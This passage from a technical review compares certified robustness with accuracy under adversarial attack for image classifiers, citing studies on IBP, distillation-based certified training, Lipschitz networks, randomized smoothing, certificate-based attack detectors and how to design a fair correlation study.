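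De Bartolomeis and colleagues used an artificial task to look for the causes of the gap. Each class lies on one of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, so the distance between the spheres sets the margin between the classes. The gap between COAP and adversarial training widened when the attacker's budget grew and when the spheres moved closer together. It also widened when the attacker could choose among more directions, which made it more likely that one of them led almost straight to the decision boundary.

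In the experiments that limited attacks to a certain number of directions, searching along each direction found the worst attack exactly. The gap between certified and adversarial training still reached 45 points on the spheres, so it can't come from an attack that works better on one kind of network. On CIFAR-10 with similar limits, the gap reached only about 5 points.

All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons during training. More unstable neurons make the relaxation looser, so the set of outputs that training has to account for includes more that no attacker could produce. If that set crosses the best decision boundary, training penalises the network for errors that cannot occur. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this directly, because no experiment can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed.

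The effect of the budget also varies more than the artificial task suggests. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, COAP's accuracy deficit relative to adversarial training grew from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 7.0 at 18/255, 14.9 at 36/255 and 24.4 at 72/255. For ℓ∞ attacks, the best certified method was 4.9 points behind at 2/255 and 7.9 behind at 4/255, but 2.5 points ahead at 8/255. The gap is usually larger for ℓ2, but the number of available directions cannot explain this, since a full ball in either norm contains a short step in every direction.

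Unstable neurons also make attacks less reliable, because each one that switches changes the gradient and makes it harder for PGD to find the worst input. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by running 50 noisy copies of each image through the networks. On MNIST at 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network. Attacks are therefore likely to come closer to the true robust accuracy on certified networks, and adversarial training's lead may come partly from adversarial inputs that the attacks missed.

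### Certified training used to resist attacks

Researchers usually tune certified training for the highest certified accuracy, so the networks in these comparisons were not tuned to withstand attacks. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) instead tuned the same kind of training for accuracy under AutoAttack.

The comparison starts with a known failure of adversarial training called catastrophic overfitting. To save computation, many researchers train on attacks made with a single gradient step, which moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The network can then stay robust to the single-step attack while its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops almost to zero. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, this happened about halfway through training at ε = 8/255 and by the third pass through the data at ε =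 24/255.

A single step finds the worst input only if the loss is nearly linear within the permitted set, and networks with tight interval bounds tend to be closer to linear there. De Palma and colleagues added an IBP term to the single-step loss in several ways. One of them, Exp-IBP, multiplies powers of the two losses:

(adversarial loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α

With a large enough α, this prevented the collapse at both perturbation sizes. At 24/255, it also took less time to train than five-step PGD and gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The same setting did worse than the simpler methods at 12/255 because De Palma and colleagues had tuned it for 24/255.

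They then trained CNN7 for longer and included pure IBP, which uses no attacks in training. The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
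| Single step with noise | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |

At 16/255, IBP and ten-step PGD differ by less than the margin of error. At 24/255, IBP is clearly ahead, and a stronger attack could not reverse this, because interval bounds alone certify 16.56% of the images for the IBP networks, more than the 15.14% that the PGD networks classify correctly under attack. But a classifier that ignores its input gets 10% on CIFAR-10, so both methods are close to the point where robustness has no practical value. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, IBP does worse than both versions of PGD.

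Depth also limits the approach. Before training, the IBP loss of the 18-layer network was more than 10¹⁰ times that of CNN7, and De Palma and colleagues could not use pure IBP on it.

Tuning for accuracy under attack again produced a network that was more robust but harder to certify. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the best setting of Exp-IBP had 38.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, nine points more than pure IBP, but interval bounds certified none of its images. A stronger verifier might certify some of them. In this setting, someone choosing between the two by IBP-certified accuracy would pick pure IBP, the less robust network.

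However, the interval bounds were somewhat informative even where they certified nothing. De Palma and colleagues found that networks trained with more attack steps had a lower IBP loss, although all of them had an IBP-certified accuracy of zero. More steps generally also gave higher accuracy under attack, so IBP loss could help rank adversarially trained networks whose certified accuracy is zero. The comparison covered only three training methods, so the idea still needs a proper test.

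### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Melis and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both kinds of training. Their method, AD-CERT, uses an adversarially trained network (the teacher) to help train a second network of the same design (the student). The loss consists of the usual IBP loss and a term that pushes the student's class probabilities on an attacked image towards the teacher's on the clean image.

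The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.9 to one class and 0.05 to another, the ideal difference between the student's logits is ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. Ordinary adversarial training uses labels of 1 and 0, so its loss keeps falling however large the difference becomes. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

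All of the networks in the next table were tested with the same attack, AutoAttack, unlike those in CTBench. The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
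| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On the photographs, making the student's robustness provable lowers its accuracy under attack by 2 to 5 points, far less than the gaps of up to 15 and 20 points that De Bartolomeis and colleagues found with older methods. Clean accuracy falls more, by almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with two other ways of learning from a teacher. RSLAD-CERT adds a term for clean images, and CC-DIST copies the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. All three used the same teachers, attack and verifier.

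| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified | Under attack | TinyImageNet, 1/255: certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 65.20% | 68.38% | 27.68% | 30.68% |
| RSLAD-CERT | 64.36% | 68.27% | 27.14% | 30.90% |
| CC-DIST | 59.80% | 69.97% | 23.57% | 32.66% |

In both settings, CC-DIST has the lowest certified accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack, so the two can be negatively related even among networks that all come from certified training. Adding this CC-DIST network to the six certified methods in CTBench at 2/255 lowers the correlation between the two from 0.995 to 0.76, although the verifiers and attacks differ slightly between the two studies.

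This comparison used the settings that Melis and colleagues had chosen for AD-CERT. The original CC-DIST work reports a certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, almost five points higher, so better tuning might remove much of the reversal. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-DIST was last on both measures.

As a control, Melis and colleagues trained a student to match a robust teacher's probabilities on clean images, without any attacks or IBP. At 2/255, the student's clean accuracy was 89.89%, slightly above the teacher's 88.67%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.72%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. At 8/255, the student's accuracy under attack was 0.52%. If the student's probabilities on clean test images closely match the teacher's, as the training was meant to ensure, a robustness score based on those probabilities alone would be about the same for both networks.

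### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Another kind of certified network makes the Lipschitz constant small by design, so it needs no relaxation of its ReLUs. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build most layers from matrices of the form

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and V contains the parameters that training adjusts. W reverses the part of its input that lies in the directions spanned by V and leaves the rest unchanged. It therefore preserves the length of every vector, and no difference between two inputs can grow as it passes through the layer. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the difference between two logits can change by at most √2 per unit of change in the input. Dividing the margin by √2 then gives a certified ℓ2 radius from a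 single run of the network.

Lai and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with about 37 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| ℓ2 size | Certified | Under attack | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

Slack also more than doubled over this range on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The proof assumes that the attacker can change the margin at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. An actual attack may change it more slowly the whole way, and the difference matters more as the distance grows. Even a network designed for proofs can therefore have a certified accuracy far below its accuracy under attack.

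Their experiments include no adversarially trained network, but De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 at two of the same ℓ2 sizes. Its accuracy under attack was 70.2% at 36/255 and 61.4% at 72/255, which is 6 and 8 points lower than the Lipschitz network's. The adversarially trained network was small, with at most 64 filters per layer, and the size difference could explain the gap. The comparison still suggests that the large ℓ2 deficit of COAP and IBP is a weakness of those methods and not of all certified training.

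Certified accuracy may be a poor guide to accuracy under attack when comparing different kinds of certified networks. Lai and colleagues attacked a larger version of their Lipschitz network with ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, and its accuracy was 68.8%. For STAPS they list a published accuracy under attack of 65.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.7%. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 111/255, and the Lipschitz network is certified on 42.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. Its ℓ2 certificates therefore guarantee an accuracy of at most 42.5% against these ℓ∞ attacks, about 20 points less than STAPS, although its accuracy under attack is about 3 points higher. At 8/255 the Lipschitz network no longer has the advantage, and Lai and colleagues report an accuracy under attack of 21.0% for it and 35.7% for SABR.

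## Attacks outside the certified set and certificates for wrong labels

Attacks outside the set a certificate covers may succeed or fail. The Lipschitz network of Lai and colleagues, for example, withstood many ℓ∞ attacks that its ℓ2 certificates did not cover. Inside the set, a certificate proves only that the decision stays the same, even if that decision is wrong. An attacker who moves an input far enough can therefore produce an input with a large certified radius for a wrong label.

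### Converting an ℓ2 radius into an ℓ∞ budget

For a perturbation δ of an input with n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when every value changes by the same amount. An ℓ2 radius R therefore covers all ℓ∞ attacks of size ε only if R is at least √n · ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.4. A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.435, and one within a budget of 8/255 can have a length of up to 1.74. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ budgets up to about 2.3/255, which includes the first budget but not the second.

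These maximum lengths are realistic. The perturbation from a single-step gradient attack reaches them unless some pixels are already close to black or white.

In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 covers ℓ2 attacks only up to a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), because an ℓ2 attacker can put the entire change into one input value. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore protect against different sets of changes, neither of which contains the other.

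The same ℓ2 radius covers a smaller change to every value at once in a larger image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by a single brightness step has an ℓ2 length of 1.52. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 0.95, so it cannot certify any photograph of this size against that change.

Shifting an image by a single pixel can move it far outside the certified set. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a black left half and a white right half. Moving the edge one pixel to the left changes 32 pixels from 0 to 1 in all three colour channels, so the change has an ℓ2 norm of √96, or about 9.8. That is almost 20 times a certified radius of 0.5, though a person would hardly notice the shift.

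### Comparing certified ℓ2 accuracy with attacked ℓ∞ accuracy

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) evaluate HyCAS, a network that limits how much differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer and adds random noise inside the network. They plot certified ℓ2 accuracy against the radius and accuracy under ℓ∞ attack against the attack size. Both curves have to fall, because fewer images withstand larger perturbations. The paper describes the fall as a trade-off in which a larger certified radius inevitably reduces robustness to attacks, but the plot doesn't show that networks with better certificates are easier to attack.

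Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. Starting from ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10, they added the four components of HyCAS one at a time. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 rose from 32.4% to 44.3%, and accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 rose from 57.5% to 70.1%. Each component raised both, and the correlation between the two across the five models is 0.99.

The guarantee explains little of this agreement. A certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover attacks of size 8/255, and HyCAS with σ = 0.5 certifies 23.4% of the images at radius 1.5 and 12.5% at radius 2.0. The accuracy it guarantees under these attacks is therefore between 12.5% and 23.4%, far below the measured 70.1%.

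The two columns may describe different trained networks, because Dhar and colleagues give one training procedure with random noise for certified results and another with adversarial training for attacked results. Their attack also holds the internal noise fixed while it searches, and the network then draws fresh noise for the test. They mention that attacks that average over internal noise have often broken other randomized defences, so such an attack might lower the 70.1% considerably.

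*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* smooths language models that detect network intrusions, adding noise only to the features that an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 of these features and HIKARI-2021 has 25. The study compares accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.05 and 0.15 with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of the same size. The last two columns below give the ℓ2 radius that would cover each attack and the certified accuracy at that radius.

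| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack size | Accuracy under attack | Certified at the same number | ℓ2 radius needed | Certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 91.4% | 67.5% | 0.187 | 55.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 91.4% | 59.4% | 0.561 | 0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 98.4% | 81.7% | 0.250 | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 100% | 70.0% | 0.750 | 0% |

The zeros follow from the number of noisy copies. With 200 copies and σ = 0.25, no radius can exceed 0.456, so no certificate can cover an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.15.

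The study calls its comparison a consistency check and acknowledges that the norms differ. It also notes that accuracy under attack counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all inputs. The attack is also weak, because it reuses perturbations made against a different model. On HIKARI-2021, accuracy rose from 98.4% to 100% when the attack budget tripled. A perfect attack could not do worse with a larger budget, because it could still use every smaller perturbation.

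Tables of this kind can show a correlation if they cover enough models under the same two tests. They cannot be used to measure slack, and the certified column is not a lower bound for the attacked column. On CIC-IDS-2018, a perfect attack of size 0.05 could reduce accuracy to 55.0%, below the 67.5% the study lists beside it.

### Whether certification helps against other changes

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification against attacks bounded in an ℓp norm (a family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞). They start from two common objections. One is that norm limits are too weak an assumption, because real attackers don't have to obey them. The other is that they are too strong, because they let the attacker set every input value, which requires complete control over what the classifier receives.

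Their defence rests on four premises:

- Resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. If people can't see a change, it should not alter the decision.
- Nobody can define formally which images look alike to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once.
- The methods carry over to other changes. A rotation, for example, depends on an angle, and a verifier can bound the angle instead of the pixels.
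- Some experiments have found that improving ℓp robustness also improves robustness to other changes.

Under the first premise, ℓp robustness is necessary for security but not sufficient. The second explains why certificates use norms, but it doesn't make norms a better description of attackers. The third concerns the technique, since a verifier can't derive a certificate for rotations from a radius in pixels and has to produce a new one.

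Only the fourth premise directly concerns prediction, and it is about robustness in general, not certified radii. *Beyond Accuracy* also found no significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to image corruptions in its broad pool of models. The argument is a good reason to keep working on certification, but it only weakly supports expecting the network with larger radii to better withstand rotations or stickers.

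### Large radii for wrong labels

Mangal and colleagues assume that a perturbation of size ε never changes an input's true class, so that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Without this assumption, keeping the same label can be a mistake. Suppose that turning 20 black pixels white makes a handwritten 3 into an 8. The ℓ2 distance between the two images is √20, or about 4.5. If a classifier correctly labels the 3 with a certified ℓ2 radius of 5, the certificate proves that it mislabels the 8 as a 3.

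An attacker can exploit the same property. Let x be the original input and x̂ an attacked version with a different label. The certified regions around them cannot overlap, because a point in both would have two labels. The radii therefore satisfy

r(x) + r(x̂) ≤ ‖x̂ − x‖

If the original input has a radius of 0.4 and the attacker moves it by 1.0, the wrong label can have a certified radius of up to 0.6. The radius is exactly 0.6 if the boundary is flat, the certificates are exact, and the attacker moves the input straight across the boundary. The attacked input then has a larger radius than the original, and both certificates are valid. Someone who sees only the attacked input can't tell from the radius that its label is wrong.

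Attackers who ignore the norm limit can change the input even more. A shift or a change of colour can have a very large ℓ2 norm and still leave the picture looking natural, so it can move the input far into the wrong class's region.

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, used verifiers to prove that whole regions of inputs receive a wrong label. On a CIFAR-10 network, one region contained about 10⁵⁷³ adversarial images, an average of about 1.5 choices for each of an image's 3,072 values. They also measured how strongly an attack fools a smoothed classifier, using the radius around the attacked input within which the wrong label is certified. They report that their examples were significantly more effective against smoothing than the individual attacks they started from.

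### The received radius as an attack detector

The inequality above suggests a way to detect attacks. If an attacker moves an input by at most ε and changes its label, the attacked input's certified radius is at most ε. Mangal and colleagues state that a received input with a certified radius above ε therefore cannot be the result of a successful attack within that budget. A defender could flag every input whose radius is below ε.

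If the certificate applies to the classifier in use, this rule catches every successful attack within the budget. It also flags every clean input with a radius below ε, so its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the verifier can't certify at ε. With a looser proof, the rule catches just as many attacks but raises more false alarms, and if the verifier certifies nothing, the rule flags every input.

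*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and false-alarm rates for several such rules. Each cell gives the share of successful attacks detected, then the share of clean images flagged. SortNet is a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit. The last two rows use a detector the paper proposes.

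| Rule and dataset | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet radius, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 22.0% | 100% / 59.0% | 100% / 86.0% |
| Smoothing radius, CIFAR-10 | 53.0% / 60.2% | 95.8% / 96.0% | 100% / 100% |
| Smoothing radius, ImageNet | 34.0% / 17.0% | 62.5% / 36.0% | 85.5% / 51.0% |
| Proposed detector, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 29.5% | 100% / 74.8% | 100% / 92.7% |
| Proposed detector, ImageNet | 99.5% / 9.0% | 99.8% / 24.6% | 99.6% / 34.4% |

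On CIFAR-10, the smoothing radius did not work as a detector of attacked images. At ε = 0.1 it flagged clean images more often than attacked ones, and at ε = 0.05 it flagged 46.0% of clean images but only 38.5% of attacked ones. It was somewhat informative on ImageNet, where it flagged attacked images up to twice as often as clean ones.

The missed attacks are consistent with the theorem because they fooled the base network, while the certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier, which may still give the right label with a large radius. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that checks whether the base network and the smoothed classifier give the same label. On CIFAR-10, it detected at least 93.5% of attacks but also flagged at least 93.2% of clean images.

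For SortNet, they report that a rule based on their own theorem lowers false alarms at ε = 0.3 from 59.0% to 31.5%. The theorem includes the original input's margin, which a defender doesn't know, so they set it to zero. The rule then divides the received input's margin by the Lipschitz constant and a fixed factor, and compares the result with ε. This still compares a certified radius with ε, so the improvement seems to come from converting margins into radii differently, not from a new principle of detection.

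Their proposed detector works on ordinary networks, whose Lipschitz constants are unknown. It attacks the received input z within a distance of ε and obtains a second point z′. Let q be the margin of the class that the network gives to z. The detector estimates the slope as L′ = (q(z) − q(z′))/(cε), where c is a constant, and flags the input if

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ cL′ε

Substituting L′ turns the right side into q(z) − q(z′), and the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector, which uses an attack distance rather than a certified radius, therefore flags an input exactly when its class no longer ranks first after the attack.

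Detection rates are high because a successfully attacked input always has a differently labelled point within ε, namely the original, and the detector's attack only has to find that point or another like it. The false alarms are clean images whose label the same attack can change, so the detector works well only on a network that is already robust. Results with adversarial training confirm this. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, it cut the false-alarm rate of a second detector, whose rates were almost the same as the first's, from 93.6% to 32.2%.

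False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 CIFAR-10 images are attacks. At ε = 0.1, the proposed detector would catch all 100 but also flag about 29,500 clean images, so only about one alarm in 300 would be real.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked their detectors by searching within ε for the inputs with the largest margin for a wrong class. None of these attacks got past the detectors on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. They report that about 76% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 are both flagged and certified as detectable, but checking this requires the original image, which the defender doesn't have. They make no claim about attackers who exceed ε. Such an attacker can move the input more than ε past the boundary, where it has a larger radius and the rule accepts it.

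### Faulty programs and random numbers

A correct theorem can still yield a wrong certificate if the program that applies it makes rounding errors or, in smoothing, uses poor random noise. Suppose an input lies 0.3 from a flat boundary and the program assumes noise with σ = 0.5, but the generator produces noise only half as wide. Fewer noisy copies then cross the boundary, and the program reports a radius of 0.6 instead of 0.3, so an attack of size 0.4 can succeed within the reported radius. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that someone could cause such errors deliberately. They changed one bit in every 64 inside a random number generator, which made smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute.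 They also describe an accidental case from 2012, when the textbook method of generating noise with floating-point numbers produced the wrong distribution and broke a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

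## How to test the link fairly

Most experiments so far have compared radii with attacks while mainly testing a new verifier, score or training method. A study designed for the comparison would first choose which claim to test. Testing whether radii rank one network's images correctly requires only that network and thousands of images. Testing whether they rank networks correctly requires dozens of networks, though a developer who only wants the best network cares mainly about the order of the top few. Ranking networks is the best main question, because a score that did it reliably could replace many attacks that require heavy computation.

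### The same images, norm and budget on both sides

A fair test uses the same trained networks, test images, norm and perturbation budget for the certificate and the attack. Otherwise the guarantee doesn't apply to the accuracy measured under attack, and a correlation between that accuracy and the certified radius could have many causes.

A fair test has to measure accuracy under attack over all test images, including those the network misclassifies without an attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and one trained with CROWN-IBP, both at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. Over the full test set, the CROWN-IBP network's accuracy under attack was 25.8%, about half of the adversarially trained network's 49.4%. Counting only correctly classified images makes the CROWN-IBP network look far more robust,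 because the attack succeeded on 14.8% of them, compared with 41.3% for the adversarially trained network. But that count leaves out most of the test set for the CROWN-IBP network, which classified only 35.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.2% for the adversarially trained network.

### Which networks to compare

In the largest related experiment, *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings in combination. These included the architecture (three options), the training method (ordinary or one of three kinds of adversarial training), the number of attack steps, the use of extra data, and whether training stopped early. They then tested how well about two dozen scores, such as margins and estimated Lipschitz constants, tracked robustness. None of the scores was a certified radius and none of the networks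 had certified training, so a study of certificates would have to add both.

Variety matters because a single setting can produce a correlation by itself, as the size of the training attack may have done for He and colleagues. Networks with the same recipe (architecture, training method and settings) also provide less information than their number suggests. If each recipe has m networks whose results have a correlation of ρ with one another, n networks are worth about

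n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 24 recipes, five networks each and ρ = 0.8, the 120 networks are worth about 29. Intervals should therefore come from resampling whole recipes and not single networks, a precaution that would have widened the interval for Kent's correlation.

A fair test still requires several training runs per recipe, each with a different random seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness varied widely between networks that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation was larger than many of the improvements that papers on certified robustness report. The networks' certified robustness on one test set correlated strongly with their certified robustness on a second for MNIST, but only weakly for a dataset for identifying frost on Mars.

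A useful extra check is to certify half of the test images and attack the other half. The guarantee for one half doesn't cover the other, so any remaining correlation is due to the networks and not to a shared set of easy images.

All training methods also need equal tuning. In published results for MNIST at 0.3, IBP had about 8% more certified errors than the best newer method. When Mao and colleagues tuned and verified all methods in the same way, the difference fell to about 2.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their versions of IBP and CROWN-IBP certified about three percentage points more images than the published ones. A study that copied certified accuracies from separate papers would partly measure how much effort each team put into tuning.

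### Fixing the cost of the certificate

Certified accuracy depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run. If 10,000 images all reach a limit of 1,000 seconds each, verification takes 116 days on one machine, which explains why Mao and colleagues stopped after ten for their adversarially trained networks. A fair study uses the same verifier, hardware, time limit and images for every network, and reports how many images remained undecided. It also needs a second verifier, since α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN ranked the same five networks in almost opposite orders.

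For smoothed classifiers, the number of noisy copies, the permitted risk of error and the treatment of abstentions take the place of the time limit. If one classifier is certified with 100 copies and another with 100,000, part of the difference between their certificates comes from the number of copies.

### How strong the attack has to be

*Beyond Accuracy* shows how a weak attack can give misleading results. The study compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including robustness to attacks. It measured robustness mainly by the share of clean accuracy that classifiers kept under two gradient attacks, one with a single step and one with ten. Nineteen networks trained with A1, a modern recipe with 600 passes through the data, kept 47% of their accuracy. Standard versions kept 12%, and a separate group of adversarially trained networks kept 52%. On this test, A1 training looked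 almost as good as adversarial training.

Under AutoAttack, the A1 networks kept only 5% accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones kept 68%. The second figure is higher than under the weaker attacks, so the two tests probably used different budgets and their accuracies can't be compared directly, but the contrast between the groups is still clear. Because the stronger attack almost removes the advantage of A1 training, gradient masking is a likelier explanation for it than the study's suggestion that A1 training moves the decision boundary away from the data.

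AutoAttack is only a minimum. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to also design attacks for the particular defence, such as one that targets a smoothed classifier's vote over noisy copies of an image. An image should count as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under every attack.

Some simple checks can reveal a broken attack:

- Accuracy should not rise when the budget grows.
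- With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero, unless the classifier ignores its input.
- More steps and more random starts should make no further difference. If they still lower accuracy, the attack stopped too early.
- An attack without gradients, or one copied from another network, should not beat the gradient attack. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading.

Passing all four doesn't prove that an attack is strong, but failing one shows that the measured accuracy is too high.

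Researchers sometimes use weaker attacks to save computing time. Kim and colleagues used PGD with ten steps because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. To check this choice, they ran both attacks on 30 networks from RobustBench and compared the measured gaps between training and test robustness. The gaps under the two attacks were almost proportional for 28 of the 30 networks. One of the two exceptions was trained with a method that directly maximises margins in the input space. A study of certified radii can't dismiss such a network as an outlier, since radii are meant to measure those margins. To save time, it would be better to run the full set of attacks on 1,000 random images per network than to run a weak attack on all 10,000. The standard error of the measured accuracy would be at most 1.6 percentage points.

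The attack should also be independent of the score. Kim and colleagues chose PGD partly because several of their scores already used it, and they present this as a gain in consistency. But a network on which PGD fails can then get both a good score and a high accuracy, which is the same problem as in Kent's experiment.

### Floor effects

In *Beyond Accuracy*, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all the networks that lacked robust training. Across the collection, the mean robustness score fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and its standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. Almost every network then scores close to zero, which leaves little variation to predict (a floor effect).

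When networks have similar accuracies under attack, sampling error can make even a perfect predictor look poor. Suppose a group of networks has a mean accuracy under attack of 4%, with a true standard deviation of half a percentage point. Measuring each network on 1,000 separately drawn images adds random errors of about 0.62 points. A score that matched the true accuracies exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with the measured ones. Adding a few adversarially trained networks with accuracies of 60% or 70% would produce a high correlation, but only because the score separates the two groups.

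*Beyond Accuracy* prefers the weaker attacks because of the collapse, and cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack makes easily detectable changes and is sensitive to image resolution. But some of the variation under a weak attack arises only because the attack fails more often on some networks than on others. In this collection, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so the choice of measure changed the order of the networks considerably. A better remedy is to keep the strong attack and shrink its budget. Two networks with 0% accuracy at 8/255 might have 30% and 50% at 0.5/255. Another option is the median attack distance, which can differ between networks that all fail at the chosen budget.

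Certified accuracy can't rank the two adversarially trained networks of Mao and colleagues, because both score about zero at 2/255. A binary search for the largest certifiable radius on each image would give both networks a positive score. Taking the median of these radii, with misclassified images counted as zero, would also avoid giving easy inputs too much weight, as the ACR does.

### Correlations within and across groups

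A trend that appears in every group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated Kendall's τ both across all networks and within each training method. They mainly studied the gap between training and test robustness, but repeated the analysis for test accuracy under PGD. The table gives four of those results. The standard deviation measures how much τ varied between the four training methods.

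| Score, measured on training images | τ, all networks | Mean τ within a training method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.40 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| Probability margin, clean images | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.21 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity to noise in the weights, attacked images | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The last two scores look equally good in the pooled data. Within a single training method, however, the margin on attacked images keeps most of its correlation, while the sensitivity score loses half of its correlation and varies enormously. Kim and colleagues explain that the sensitivity score mostly separates robust networks from non-robust ones. Margins on clean images have a weakly negative relation to accuracy under attack, so scores that compare networks by their confidence may be unreliable.

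The local Lipschitz estimate is the closest of these scores to Kent's susceptibility ratio. It divides the change in a network's output under PGD by the size of the perturbation. Its τ of −0.40 means it orders about 70% of pairs correctly. For normally distributed data, Kent's correlation of −0.911 would correspond to a τ of about −0.73. The two scores differ in detail, but the relation was clearly weaker in this larger and more varied pool. The relation held about equally well within training methods, so it did not just reflect a difference between ordinary and robust training.

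Accuracy under attack was harder to predict than the gap between training and test robustness. When Kim and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the more robust networks, the regressions explained 86% to 91% of the variance in the gap. For test accuracy under attack, 19 of the 24 regressions explained less than a quarter of the variance.

Kim and colleagues also changed one setting at a time. The standard deviations of τ were large for every score, and they concluded that no score can perfectly estimate the gap between training and test robustness, although the size of the input gradient tracked it consistently. Part of the spread in τ is unavoidable because the number of attack steps had only two options, so each comparison of that setting involves two networks and τ can only be 1 or −1. In these comparisons, the local Lipschitz estimate had a mean τ of −0.70 with test accuracy under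 attack and a standard deviation of 0.72, as expected for a score that ranks 85% of pairs correctly.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging altogether. They study how well ordinary networks do on new data, but their argument also applies to certified radii. If a score orders 95% of pairs correctly in nine groups but only 10% in the tenth, its average of 86.5% hides the failure in the tenth. They propose judging a score by its worst group instead. In more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, each of their 24 scores failed completely in at least one setting, and none had a better worst case than a coin toss.

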